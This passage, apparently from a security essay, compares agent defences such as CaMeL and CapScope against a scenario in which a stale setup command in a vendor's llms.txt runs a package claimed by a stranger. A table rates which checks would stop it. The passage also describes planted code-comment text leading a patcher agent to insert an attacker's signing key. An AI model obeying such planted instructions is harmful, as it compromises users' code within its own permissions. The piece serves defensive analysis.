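Documentation is a particular problem for CaMeL. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that such designs can't handle tasks in which the untrusted text specifies the steps. If a user asks an agent to follow library X's setup guide, the first model would have to plan the steps without seeing the guide. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that these designs will become more useful as models get better at planning. Better planning could help with a familiar library, but not with a step that appears only in a new guide. CapScope suits this kind of work better because its agents can change their plans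 as they read. But this also lets planted text redirect an agent towards anything its permissions allow.

### One stale command, all the checks

Suppose a user asks an agent to add library X, and the library's llms.txt contains the command `npx library-x-setup`, much like the stale references Hertz and colleagues found on 120 sites. The vendor never registered that name, and a stranger claimed it a week ago.

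| Check | Would it stop the stranger's code? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher tests the command | Yes, if done in time or if the test includes the owner | The command failed until the stranger claimed the name |
| Publisher registers the name | Yes, if done in time | The stranger could not have claimed it |
| Alerts and signatures for llms.txt | No | The vendor wrote the text, and nobody changed it |
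| Trusted or staged publishing | No | The stranger owns the package and can approve its releases |
| Install scripts turned off | Only code in those scripts | npx still runs the package's command |
| 24-hour waiting period | No | The package is a week old |
| Removing hidden text | No | The command is visible |
| Tool fingerprints | No | The command is not in a tool description |
| Package age check | Yes, if the minimum age is over a week | The package is new |
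| Package owner check | Yes | The owner is not the vendor |
| Permission prompt | Probably not | The command matches the vendor's documentation |
| Sandbox, network and credential limits | No, but they limit the damage | The code runs with less to steal and fewer places to send it |
| CapScope | Only if the task's limit excludes the command | The user's request may require setup commands |
| CaMeL | Only with a suitable policy | A rule against package names from web pages would also block correct ones |

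Only the owner check works no matter how long ago the stranger registered the name. A person at the prompt could make the same check, but Schneier quotes Hertz as saying that the people supervising agents don't question vendor documentation either.

### Harm that the checks allow

An agent can do harm with permissions that its task requires. In the CapScope example, an attacker could plant the text in a code comment that the patcher reads. The patcher is allowed to edit source files, so it could write the attacker's signing key without breaking any rule. Limiting it to one file would help only if the key were in a different file. Someone would still have to read the finished code or test it for that kind of flaw.

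Limits on an agent's permissions also can't stop false information. If a page wrongly says that payment amounts are in dollars instead of cents, the agent will put the error into a file it is allowed to edit. A payment in the company's test account would expose the mistake if someone compared the amount charged with the price in the shop. But if the agent writes the test from the same page, the test will check for the wrong amount and pass.
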